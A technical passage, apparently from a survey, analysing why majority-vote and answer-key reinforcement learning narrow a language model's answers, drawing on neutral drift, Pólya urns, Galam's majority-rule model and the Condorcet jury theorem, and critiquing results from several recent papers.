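D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

the probability that two random draws from the group, with replacement, give different answers. To see how D changes, draw two members of the new group. With probability 1/N both draws land on the same member, so the answers agree. Otherwise they land on two members who each copied independently from the old group, and their answers differ with probability D. The expected diversity after one round is therefore

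E[D′] = (1 − 1/N) D.

*Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) uses the same argument for pairs of genes. Only the size of the group matters, not the number of different answers.

With N = 64, each round keeps 63/64 of the expected diversity, so half is gone after ln 2 / (−ln(63/64)) ≈ 44 rounds. The question whose answers 34, 36, 40 and 50 start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 has an initial diversity of 0.64. Its expected diversity is 0.32 after 44 rounds and 0.16 after 88. In a group of eight, expected diversity halves in about five rounds. These are averages over many groups, so some groups will already be unanimous while others remain well mixed.

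Geneticists call this process neutral drift. The name is awkward here, because the drift of a training update is its expected change, and under neutral copying the expected change in every share is zero. Drift in the training sense is much closer to what geneticists call selection. *Population genetics* (2024) defines the selection coefficient as the change per generation in the logarithm of the ratio between two types. For a question with two answers, that is the change in the logit.

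A real update also moves only part of the way towards the sampled shares. If it covers a fraction a of the distance, the variance of the random movement is multiplied by a², and the proportion of diversity lost per round falls to a²/N. At a = 0.1 and N = 64, halving the diversity takes about 4,400 rounds instead of 44. Even a weak pull towards the leading answer can reduce diversity faster than this, because the pull shrinks in proportion to a, not a². When steps are small, chance therefore matters mainly for breaking ties.

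### Urns: mixed in the end, or all one colour

In the Pólya urn, early luck lasts in a different way. An urn contains balls of several colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. As with copying, a more common colour is more likely to be chosen, yet its expected share stays constant.

However, the urn never becomes uniform. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classical result that, with two colours, the share of red settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on arbitrary graphs* proves that, for any number of colours, each colour keeps a positive share in the limit.

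An urn keeps some of its diversity because each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills. If an urn starts with A balls, its expected diversity in the limit is A/(A + 1) times the starting value. An urn that starts with one red and one black ball loses a third of its expected diversity in total. One that starts with 64 balls loses about 1.5%, slightly less than a Wright–Fisher group of 64 loses in its first round.

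The outcome changes if reinforcement is strong enough. Suppose a colour with x balls is drawn with probability proportional to a weight W(x) instead of x. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) states Rubin's result that only one colour is drawn infinitely often if the sum of 1/W(x) over all x is finite. For the classical urn, W(x) = x and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. For W(x) = x², the sum is finite, so from some point on every draw is the same colour.

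The outcome is just as sensitive to adding balls of the other colour. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the colour not drawn. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the shares still converge to one half.

### Rewarding every correct answer equally

Training with an answer key gives every correct response the same reward, so the reward creates no preference among them. A math question usually has one correct final answer, so the diversity at risk is in the ways of reaching it. A programming task may have many correct programs.

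Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed a simplified policy with several equally good options and one bad one, each with its own logit. According to their theorem, under REINFORCE or GRPO, with small enough steps and no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the probability of a single good option tends to 1. They first show that the probability of the bad option tends to 0. They then argue that sampling noise keeps disturbing the balance among the good options, while the expected updates never favour the less likely ones, so the odds against the most likely option must shrink to zero.

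That last step has a gap. Let u be the amount by which the leader's logit gains on a rival's in one update. The update multiplies the rival's probability, relative to the leader's, by exp(−u), so the proof needs the average of exp(−u) to be below 1. Dang and colleagues show that the average of exp(u) is above 1, which does not imply this. If u is equally likely to be +1 or −1, for example, both averages are about 1.54.

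The gap is serious for REINFORCE without a baseline, the version in the theorem. Suppose only two options are left, both correct, and the leader has probability p. Its lead in logits grows by 2η(1 − p) with probability p and falls by 2ηp with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is zero. A random walk with zero expected change, bounded steps and no point where it stops eventually crosses every level in both directions. The leader can therefore always be overtaken, though the policy spends nearly all its time close to one option or the other. This training rule is the most like neutral copying, but it preserves the expected logit, whereas the voter model preserves the expected share.

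GRPO behaves differently because a group with only correct responses produces no update, so the random walk stops. The policy changes only through mixed groups, which contain both correct responses and errors. Every correct response in a mixed group has the same positive advantage, so an option that appears more often is reinforced more often. The logit of the leading correct option therefore rises faster on average, so GRPO favours the leader instead of copying neutrally. This also supports the theorem's conclusion for GRPO by another route. Each mixed group lowers the bad option's logit by a limited amount, so errors never stop completely, and every further mixed group favours the leader on average.

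How far this goes depends on how many errors there are to correct. Suppose two correct options start at 0.30 and 0.20 and a single wrong option at 0.50. Following the expected updates, with sampling noise averaged out, gives this path:

| Probability of the wrong option | Split between the two correct options |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 : 40 |
| 1% | 83 : 17 |
| 0.1% | 93 : 7 |

REINFORCE and GRPO follow the same path at different speeds. Under REINFORCE, going from 1% to 0.1% takes nearly eight times as many updates as going from 50% to 1%. In a training run of ordinary length, the model would therefore lose much of its diversity while still learning to be correct, and then lose the rest very slowly.

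A penalty for moving away from the reference policy changes the result. Dang and colleagues show that if penalized REINFORCE converges, the correct options end in the same proportions as in the initial policy. Correct options that start in the ratio 4:2:1 also finish in that ratio, so the penalty preserves the initial diversity but doesn't increase it.

### Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same pull under GRPO. For two correct options with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the log of their ratio is

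η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂),

where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response. They conclude that the gap widens at an increasing speed. That would be right if A⁺ stayed constant, but on average it shrinks as errors become rare. A model that is right 99% of the time produces an error in only about one group of eight in thirteen.

They also compare GRPO to a Pólya urn, which they describe as converging to "a random limit where one color dominates with positive probability". This is true if "dominates" means holding most of the balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, there is a 20% chance that one colour ends above 90%. But the probability that one colour takes over completely is zero, so the classical urn doesn't explain collapse onto a single solution, which is the purpose of the comparison. An urn with exponential weights is a better match, because adding a constant to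 a logit multiplies the option's weight by a constant. Such weights easily satisfy Rubin's condition, so one colour takes over completely, at least as long as the advantage doesn't fade.

Their simulation can directly test neutral copying. It has 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and runs for 300 steps with five random seeds for each starting ratio. When the correct outputs started equal, one came to dominate in every run, but the winner varied, so chance seems to decide it. One output won three times and the other two won once each. When the correct outputs started at 4:2:1 or at 1.5:1.2:1, the initial leader won all five runs. Under neutral copying, the leader's chance of winning would equal its starting share among the correct outputs, which is 0.57 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. It would then win all five runs with a probability of about 6% in the first case and 1%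 in the second, and the probability of both happening is less than one in a thousand. These results suggest that a pull towards the leader decides the winner when the start is uneven.

The remedy, UCPO, changes how correct responses share their reward. Its objective adds a penalty for departing from an even spread over all correct responses. In practice, UCPO splits the group's total positive advantage into two parts. A fraction 1 − τ is shared equally among the correct responses, as in GRPO, and the remaining fraction τ is shared in inverse proportion to their probability. The main experiments used τ = 0.2. With that setting, if a group has two correct responses and one is four times as probable as the other, the more probable one gets 0.88 times its usual advantage and the other gets 1.12 times.

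Lochab and colleagues prove that an even spread over the correct responses is the unique optimum of their objective, but the update they use has a weaker effect. With free logits, dividing the advantages this way multiplies the leader's expected gain on a rival by 1 − τ, so at τ = 0.2 it slows the concentration by a fifth but doesn't reverse it. It also has no effect on a question the model always gets right, because there are no advantages to divide. However, UCPO kept the three correct outputs close to balanced in the simulation, a stronger effect than this calculation gives.

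The language-model experiments used 10,000 competition problems, eight responses per question, and five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent. The last column shows the highest pass@64 among five other methods meant to preserve diversity.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO | pass@64, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
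| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

UCPO scored 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO at pass@64, but two points lower at pass@1 for the smallest model. It was less than one point ahead of the best alternative in each case, and its largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four questions out of 30. More specific evidence comes from the share of equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. UCPO raised that share from 0.182 to 0.215 on average, while simply rewarding entropy lowered it to 0.154.

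### The baseline for consensus rewards

All of these losses can occur without a reward for agreement. Majority-vote training is also subject to them, because it rewards every response that reaches the winning answer equally, whatever the reasoning. The most common route to that answer should therefore crowd out the others, as it does with an answer key. If the reasoning narrows during a TTRL run, that alone is not evidence that the vote caused it.

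A fair comparison trains the same starting model for the same number of updates with an answer key. The finding by He and colleagues that majority-vote training lowers entropy faster than training with true answers does is evidence of this kind. Under neutral copying, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.60 should win 60% of the time, which gives a second baseline for final answers. If it wins much more often, including on questions where it is wrong, something is pulling the policy towards the majority.

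## Majority reward on a single question

The majority-rule model shares the defining feature of majority-vote training, a pull towards whichever answer is ahead. Averaging and random copying both lack it. With two possible answers and groups of three, one round of majority rule changes an answer's share p by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The expected training update follows the same formula, but in ordinary training the formula gives the change in the logit rather than the probability. Both processes therefore favour the same answer, but training takes far longer to finish.

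### The majority-rule model

Shirzadi and colleagues credit Galam with the first models of repeated local majorities. In the simplest version, a large population splits at random into groups of three, everyone in a group adopts its majority opinion, and the population then mixes and splits again. Suppose a share p holds the answer 36. A group adopts 36 if all three members hold it, with probability p³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3p²(1 − p). After one round the share is

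p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If the share starts at 0.40, it falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028 over five rounds. If it starts at 0.60, it rises symmetrically to 0.972. Only shares of 0, 1/2 and 1 stay the same from one round to the next, and 1/2 is a tipping point because any deviation from it grows. *Opinion Dynamics and Unifying Principles*, a 2022 paper on Galam's models, gives the slope of the formula as 3/2 at the tipping point and 0 at both ends, so a small lead grows by half in each round. Near the end, the losing share shrinks very quickly, from p to about 3p² in each round.

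*Sociophysics* (2008), Galam's review of these models, applies the same formula to a hierarchy of elections. Groups of three each elect a representative, the representatives form new groups of three, and so on. After five levels, one seat depends on 3⁵ = 243 people at the bottom, and a party with 40% support among them has a 2.8% chance of winning it.

Krapivsky and Redner, in *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, updated agents one group at a time and found that the final consensus always matches the initial majority, except when agents stand in a line and form groups with their neighbours. This exception doesn't apply to training, because samples have no positions. In a finite population, chance can still decide a near-tie. In the voter model, by contrast, an answer that starts with 40% of the population wins 40% of the time.

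### The expected update with three samples

Suppose a model answers 36 with probability p and 34 otherwise, and we draw three responses. The table compares one round of majority rule with one training update for each possible vote.

| Votes for 36 | Probability | Majority rule: change in the group's share of 36 | Mean baseline: logit change ÷ η | Plain REINFORCE: logit change ÷ η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
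| 3 | p³ | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | +1/3 | +2/9 | +(2/3)(1 − p) |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | −1/3 | −2/9 | −(2/3)p |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 | 0 | −p |

Under majority rule, unanimous groups change nothing and each split group converts one member out of three. Weighting the changes by their probabilities gives

p²(1 − p) − p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) = 3p² − 2p³ − p,

which is p′ − p, as it should be. At p = 0.40 it equals −0.048, the drop from 0.400 to 0.352.

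With a mean baseline, training has the same structure. Unanimous groups produce no update, and each split group moves the logit by a fixed amount towards its majority. The drift is therefore the same expression times 2/3. GRPO replaces 2/9 with √2/3 and multiplies the expression by √2. Plain REINFORCE gives exactly

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

but by another route, as Ding shows. The contributions of the two kinds of split group cancel, and the whole drift comes from unanimous groups. Shafayat and colleagues used a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response with the average of the others. It multiplies the mean-baseline advantages by K/(K − 1) and leaves the shape of the drift unchanged.

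The exact match depends on the group size. If the winner has a share s of the group, majority rule raises that share by 1 − s, the mean baseline moves the logit by s(1 − s), and GRPO moves it by √(s(1 − s)). In a group of three, every split is two to one, so all three changes are constants. A group of five can split three to two or four to one, and the rules weight those splits differently. For a group of five, REINFORCE has a drift of F × [1 + 2p(1 − p)], while majority rule changes the share by F × [1 + 3p(1 − p)]. Ding finds that, for two answers and any group of at least three, all three training methods still push the logit towards the leading answer, with no push at an exact tie.

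### Why training is slower

A logit is a poor measure of distance near certainty. Moving it from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving it from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. Natural policy gradient, a variant of the method, corrects for this by dividing the update by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to a change in the parameter. For one logit, the Fisher information is p(1 − p). The logit then moves at the rate 2p − 1, and the probability moves at p(1 − p) times that rate, which is F. A small step of size η produces the same change as a round of majority rule in which only a fraction η of the groups meet.

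Ordinary policy gradient makes no such correction. The logit changes at rate F, so the probability changes at rate p(1 − p)F. The tipping point is still 1/2, but the extra factor makes the probability approach 0 or 1 very slowly. The table shows the probability of an answer that starts at 0.60, with sampling noise averaged out. For the two gradient methods, one unit of time is 1/η updates, or ten updates at η = 0.1.

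| Leading answer reaches | Majority rule, full rounds | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 6.4 | 122 |
| 0.999 | 7 | 8.7 | 1,032 |

Under the natural gradient, the losing answer's probability eventually shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. Under the ordinary gradient, it shrinks roughly as 1/(ηt) after t updates, so each further tenfold drop takes about ten times as long as the last. Majority rule therefore predicts the winning answer well but is a poor guide to how long a minority answer survives. A real network follows neither column exactly, because its kernel and optimiser also affect the speed.

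### Ties and third answers

Real training groups usually have an even number of responses, so they can tie. In Galam's original story, a population votes on a reform and a tie defeats it, because people then keep the status quo. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) gives the tipping point for groups of four when ties go to one opinion with probability k:

p_T = [1 − 6k + √(13 − 36k + 36k²)] / [6(1 − 2k)].

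When ties always go to the same opinion, that opinion wins if it starts above 23%, while the other has to start above 77%. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) calls this minority spreading, since the favoured opinion can take over from well below half.

Training avoids this bias if the program breaks ties at random or chooses the tied answer that appeared first, because samples arrive in random order. Breaking ties alphabetically would introduce the bias. With groups of eight and a mean baseline, an answer that lost every tie would need to start with a probability above about 0.58 to win. The bias is smaller than in Galam's groups of four, but it would affect every close question in the same direction.

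Adding a third answer changes the outcome more. *Opinion dynamics in a three-choice system* extends Galam's model to three opinions, so all three members of a group can disagree. Suppose answers A, B and C start at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each three-way tie goes to a randomly chosen member's answer. After one round the shares are 0.422, 0.352 and 0.226. With only one rival, an answer at 0.40 would have lost. If three-way ties always went to C instead, C would rise to 0.366 in that round and take the lead.

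With fair ties, then, the leading answer only needs to be ahead of each rival. This matters for mathematics problems, where a model's answers are often so varied that none accounts for close to half of them. Majority rule also no longer matches the training drift exactly. In the example, it raises A by 0.022, while REINFORCE with a natural gradient would raise it at a rate of 0.024.

### The sharpening theorem

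He et al. derive convergence to the majority answer without an opinion model. They start from the usual objective, the expected reward minus β times the reference-policy penalty. For a fixed reward r, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under the majority-vote reward, the odds of the majority answer therefore rise by a factor of exp(1/β).

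A single gradient update covers only part of that distance, so exp(1/β) is an upper limit on the factor per step. The proof then takes the updated policy as the new reference, holds another vote and repeats. Under two assumptions, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1. (With a reference that stays fixed, the penalty would stop the process partway.)

The first assumption is that the same answer wins every vote. This holds for very large groups, where the most probable answer almost always wins, but it is doubtful for groups of eight. In the earlier example, where 34 had probability 0.50 and 36 had probability 0.30, 36 got more votes than 34 in about one group in five.

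The second assumption is that every update raises the majority answer's probability. This isn't enough, because the increases could shrink so quickly that the probability levels off below 1. The full proof requires each update to cover at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum, and the geometric rate of convergence depends on that fraction. Ordinary policy gradient with free logits doesn't meet this requirement, because its steps cover an ever smaller fraction of the remaining distance near certainty. The probability still goes to 1, but slowly, as the last column of the table shows. For two answers, the majority-rule comparison derives the upward drift that the theorem assumes.

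The limit on each step is also too loose to predict how fast the majority answer's odds grow. By default, He and colleagues trained without any penalty. They also tried β = 0.005, for which exp(1/β) is about 10⁸⁷. In four runs on single questions, the odds of the majority answer grew by an average of 14% to 18% per update.

The theorem also describes the final policy in more detail than the drift does, because it shows that responses with the majority answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. This holds if each step reaches the optimum exactly, but gradient updates with free logits reduce the share of the rarer routes to that answer, as they do when the reward comes from an answer key.

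### The Condorcet jury theorem

Whether this helps depends on how often the leading answer is correct. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered jurors who decide independently between two verdicts, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above 1/2, a majority is right more often than one juror, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the jury grows, but if p is below 1/2, its accuracy approaches 0. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a jury of three, 68.3% in a jury of five and about 98% in a jury of 101.

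If three jurors are each independently right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same formula as for majority rule. Condorcet's jury votes once, whereas majority rule repeats the vote, with each juror now as accurate as the previous jury. Training does this gradually, moving the accuracy of a single response towards that of the vote. Repeating the process on one question adds no information about the truth, so a model that initially favours the wrong answer becomes more reliably wrong.

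The theorem applies to a model's accuracy on one question, not its average accuracy over many. It is therefore not a reason to trust votes by any model that is right more than half the time on average, though it is often read that way. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a large vote is right only on the first half. Training every question to lock-in would lower accuracy from 60% to 50%.

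Majority-vote training can therefore raise accuracy only if majority votes are more accurate than single responses on the actual questions. Shafayat and colleagues found that the votes were more accurate on three sets of competition problems.

### Training on one question at a time

Training on a single question is the cleanest test of the theory because no other question can interfere. He et al. trained on each of four MATH-500 problems this way with the majority-vote reward, drawing 1,024 responses per update so that chance would hardly affect the vote. The leading answer on each problem started with only 6.6% to 15.1% of the responses and never lost its lead. All four answers gained share in each of the first ten updates, and after 50 updates they had between 98.5% and 99.8%.

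These results support the predicted direction and the claim that a plurality is enough, but they fit the predicted speed less well. All four answers jumped between updates 15 and 20, one of them from 26% to 80%. With free logits and GRPO, the logit should move at a nearly constant speed across that range, but it moved several times faster between those updates than before or after them. The optimiser or a change in the kernel may be responsible.

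In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems from the same set, again one at a time, for 100 updates with eight responses each. This time the reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, which favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. They checked whether the model's greedy response, which takes the most probable token at every step, was correct. On 22 problems, training didn't change whether it was correct and only made the model more confident. On the other three, the greedy response went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

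The flips are consistent with sharpening. On the two problems where the greedy answer went from wrong to right, the response with the highest reward was usually correct during training. The most probable response also may not give the most probable final answer, because many responses can lead to the same answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that confidence-based rewards rarely correct a model on the question it is training on, but only indirect evidence about majority votes.

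### The rise and fall on large question sets

Training on thousands of questions gives a less clear-cut result. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance of training with an answer key, then declined. The decline coincided with a jump in both the majority-vote reward and the divergence from the original model. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with 1.

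Sharpening on separate questions can produce a mild version of this curve. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the correct one has probability 0.75 on 60% of the questions and 0.45 on the rest, so average accuracy starts at 63%. If each question follows F independently, accuracy first rises to about 67%, because the correct answers have larger leads, which grow faster. The wrong answers' smaller leads then catch up, and accuracy falls to 60%.

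If each question evolves separately, accuracy can't fall below the share of questions where the correct answer starts ahead, because the correct answer wins on all of them. The questions also can't all move to the answer 1 unless 1 led on every one. A fall to near-zero accuracy must therefore involve influence between questions through shared parameters. This is consistent with the finding that small training sets stayed stable while large ones collapsed.

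The difficulty of the questions also matters. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse during ten passes over an older set of AIME problems. On the easier MATH training set, collapse came only after more than two passes. They also trained on the easiest third of the 17,000 problems, chosen either by the model's true accuracy or by the size of its majority. In these runs, the reward quickly settled at about 0.9 and performance held up for three passes. On easy questions the leading answer is more often correct, and a large lead leaves little for further training to change.

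He and colleagues compared the majority-vote reward with four rewards that measure a model's certainty directly, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The failures looked different:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty (distance of token probabilities from uniform) | Gradual loss of accuracy, with small gains beforehand |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
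| Token-level entropy | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from how the rewards are calculated. Multiplying token probabilities penalises every extra token, so short responses score well. Averaging over tokens lets a model raise its score by adding predictable repetitions. A vote on final answers rewards neither brevity nor repetition, and majority rule does not explain these failures.

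Of the majority-vote training settings, group size is the easiest to compare with the theory. Runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 updates and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with four or eight lasted the full pass of about 270. At p = 0.60, GRPO's drift is about twice as large with 32 responses as with eight, because the leading answer wins the vote more reliably. Larger groups therefore make the vote more accurate but also hasten collapse. He et al. found an even stronger effect from splitting batches. When they split each batch of 64 questions into 64 single-question updates, so that most updates relied on votes by an earlier version of the policy, training collapsed within 20 batches, or about 1,280 updates. Even the most stable settings failed after roughly 1,000 batches.

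### The Model Collapse Step

Different models collapse at different times, so He and colleagues proposed using the timing to choose a model for reinforcement learning. Their Model Collapse Step is the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of majority-vote rewards that match those from an answer key. Below 1%, nearly all of the model's answers to a question are the same, and they are almost always wrong.

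They compared it with the improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass of training with an answer key. They also tested the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, an indicator that needs no training.

| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain with answer key (points) | pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
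| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

The Model Collapse Step has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the gain, compared with 0.85 for the pass@k gap. This is impressive, but there are only seven models, five of them from the Qwen family, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. With settings that speed up collapse, the method required generating 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with an answer key.

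He and colleagues also say that the indicator needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy in a way that requires an answer key. A version without an answer key would have to detect collapse differently, such as by checking whether the model gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

They attribute the indicator's success to the sharpening theorem, arguing that collapse begins when training shifts from amplifying correct answers to amplifying wrong ones. But the theorem covers one question at a time and doesn't predict when a model will abandon its correct answers. The correlation may exist only because models with better initial answers both resist collapse and learn more from an answer key. Qwen3-4B-Base, which collapsed well before the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, would be a harder test. If the indicator is right, the larger model should gain less from an answer key.

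## Which answer wins when two are close

Under majority rule, the answer that starts in the lead wins each question. When two answers start tied, the drift F is zero, so the rule doesn't predict a winner. Randomness in the votes then determines which answer pulls ahead.

Farther from a tie, the drift outweighs the noise because a steady drift grows in proportion to the number of updates, n, while the sum of independent random errors grows only in proportion to √n. For example, with two answers, groups of eight and REINFORCE with a mean baseline, the random part of a typical update is about five times as large as the drift when the leader has a probability of 0.55. With a step size of 0.1, random movement alone would need about 20 updates to erase the lead. The drift would roughly double the lead over those updates, so an upset is possible but unlikely. With a step size of 0.01, random movement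 would need about 2,000 updates, and the drift would determine the winner long before then.

### Early accidents that become permanent

Economists know this pattern from markets. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can give one technology an early lead, which attracts more adopters, and the market can lock in to a technology that isn't the most efficient. Such a process is path-dependent, meaning that early accidents affect where it ends up. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, since a gauge is more useful to a railway the more of its neighbours use it. Arthur's earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, contrasts path-dependent processes with those in which small events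 average out.

Early draws affect the final shares of the colours in a classical Pólya urn. In a strongly reinforced urn, which is closer to majority-vote training, they affect which colour wins. Researchers can rerun training, unlike a market, from the same starting point with different random samples. The share of reruns in which a question ends on a different answer directly measures that question's path dependence.

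### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

A vote can be wrong because of the model or because of the sample, and Wang and colleagues give an exact formula for how these errors combine when there are two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is

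U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

This equals V when the most probable answer is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. If the correct answer has probability p, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

V ≤ exp(−2K(p − 1/2)²).

The bound falls exponentially with the group size K, but it is loose. The table compares it with the exact value at p = 0.6 when ties are broken at random.

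| Group size | Bound on V | Exact V |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.6% | 21.3% |
| 64 | 27.8% | 5.4% |

With 16 responses, the bound is useless because it is above 50%, which V can never exceed. Reducing V below 5% takes 67 responses, but the bound doesn't fall below 5% until 150. The bound's rate of decline, about 2% per extra response, is nearly right, but the bound omits a further factor that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

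If the correct answer instead has a probability of 0.4, V takes the same values but is now the probability of a correct label. Increasing the number of responses from 16 to 64 then cuts that probability from 21.3% to 5.4%.

Wang and colleagues saw both effects in training. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on AMC with 16, 32 or 64 responses per question, larger groups gave steadier labels and steadier gains in accuracy. When they trained a general-purpose model of the same size on AIME 2025, its majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. The average share of responses giving the majority answer rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

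PC-Dr.DPO, the paper's own method, makes more cautious updates when the majority is narrow. It matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of those 24 are ties on AIME 2025 in which all four methods collapsed. In both cases the untrained model was right less than 1% of the time, so more cautious updates could hardly have helped.

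### The lock-in law

One wrong label matters little if later votes correct it. Hwang and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that the runner-up wins the whole race. Let ζ₀ be the leader's initial advantage, measured as the difference between the two logits. If every answer has its own logit and the step size η is small, then

P(runner-up wins) ≈ Φᶜ(ζ₀ / (σ̄√η)),

where Φᶜ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. An upset is therefore plausible only if the initial gap is comparable to σ̄√η.

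The constant σ̄ combines the noise of all the votes, giving more weight to early ones:

σ̄² = ∫ v(t) exp(−2I(t)) dt.

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by η, and v is the variance of the random movement in the gap. By time t, the drift has multiplied a small initial gap by exp(I(t)). A random shift at time t must therefore be exp(I(t)) times as large as one at the start to affect the outcome equally.

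With only two answers, v and the growth rate r are constant near a tie, and the formula reduces to σ̄² = v/(2r). For groups of eight with a mean baseline, v = 0.198 and r = 0.410, so σ̄ is 0.49. At a step size of 0.1, half of the variance that decides which answer wins comes from the first eight or nine updates.

The table compares the law's results for this case with those of the voter model, in which an answer's chance of winning equals its starting share.

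| Runner-up starts at | Runner-up wins, η = 0.1 | Runner-up wins, η = 0.01 | Runner-up wins, voter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 40% | 21% | 49% |
| 48% | 30% | 5% | 48% |
| 45% | 10% | 0.002% | 45% |
| 40% | 0.5% | effectively never | 40% |

As the step size shrinks, the results approach those of majority rule in a large population, where the runner-up never wins. The law is a good approximation even for fairly large steps. Hwang and colleagues solved the two-answer case exactly for groups of eight. When the starting gap equals σ̄√η, the law gives the runner-up a 15.9% chance of winning, while the exact chance is 15.7% at η = 0.1 and 14.3% at η = 1.

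Larger groups reduce the noise in the race much more slowly than they reduce errors in a single vote. By the same formula, increasing the group from eight to 64 responses lowers σ̄ only from 0.49 to about 0.28. This is because V falls exponentially with group size only when the leader's probability is fixed above one half, but the race is decided near a tie, where even large groups often pick the runner-up.

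If three or more answers are nearly tied for first place, the law adds independent normal noise to each one's starting logit, and the answer with the largest total wins. For three leaders whose starting logits are spaced half of σ̄√η apart, it predicts chances of winning of 63.0%, 27.2% and 9.8%. In 120,000 simulated runs, the frequencies were 63.1%, 27.1% and 9.8%.

Answers that start clearly behind the leaders almost never win if all logits move freely. Hwang and colleagues simulated 240,000 races with two leaders at about 0.2 each and six other answers at about 0.1 each. None of the six ever won, although together they started with most of the probability.

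### How trailing answers move the tipping point

In a network, each vote tends to lower the logits of trailing answers, and the kernel passes part of that change on to the leaders. If one leader is more strongly linked to the trailing answers, its logit falls with theirs, and the tipping point between the leaders is no longer at a tie.

Hwang and colleagues add this shift to the law:

P(runner-up wins) ≈ Φᶜ((ζ₀ + B) / (σ̄√η)).

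Here B is the total push on the gap from the trailing answers, with later pushes discounted as before, and σ̄ now includes the trailing answers' noise. (This B is unrelated to the error indicator in the previous formula.) Smaller steps reduce the noise but not B, so the kernel matters most when steps are small.

In one of the paper's three-answer examples, the trailing answer starts with probability 0.2 and the kernel favours the second answer. With groups of eight, the first answer needs a lead of 0.084 logits, or about 41.7% to 38.3%, to have an even chance of winning. From an exact tie, at a step size of 0.01, the formula gives the second answer a 96% chance of winning, compared with 50% under a law without B.

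A kernel can let a trailing answer win. In another example, four answers start at 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. The fourth answer keeps losing votes, and the kernel turns its losses into gains for the third, which won 90% of simulated runs. A formula that considers only the two leaders cannot predict this, so Hwang and colleagues check before training whether the leaders are expected to stay ahead. If not, they run a full simulation.

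### Tests on MMLU-Pro

The test of the theory used ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 for each of three models. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the logits of the ten letters determined the whole answer distribution. Training used LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters.

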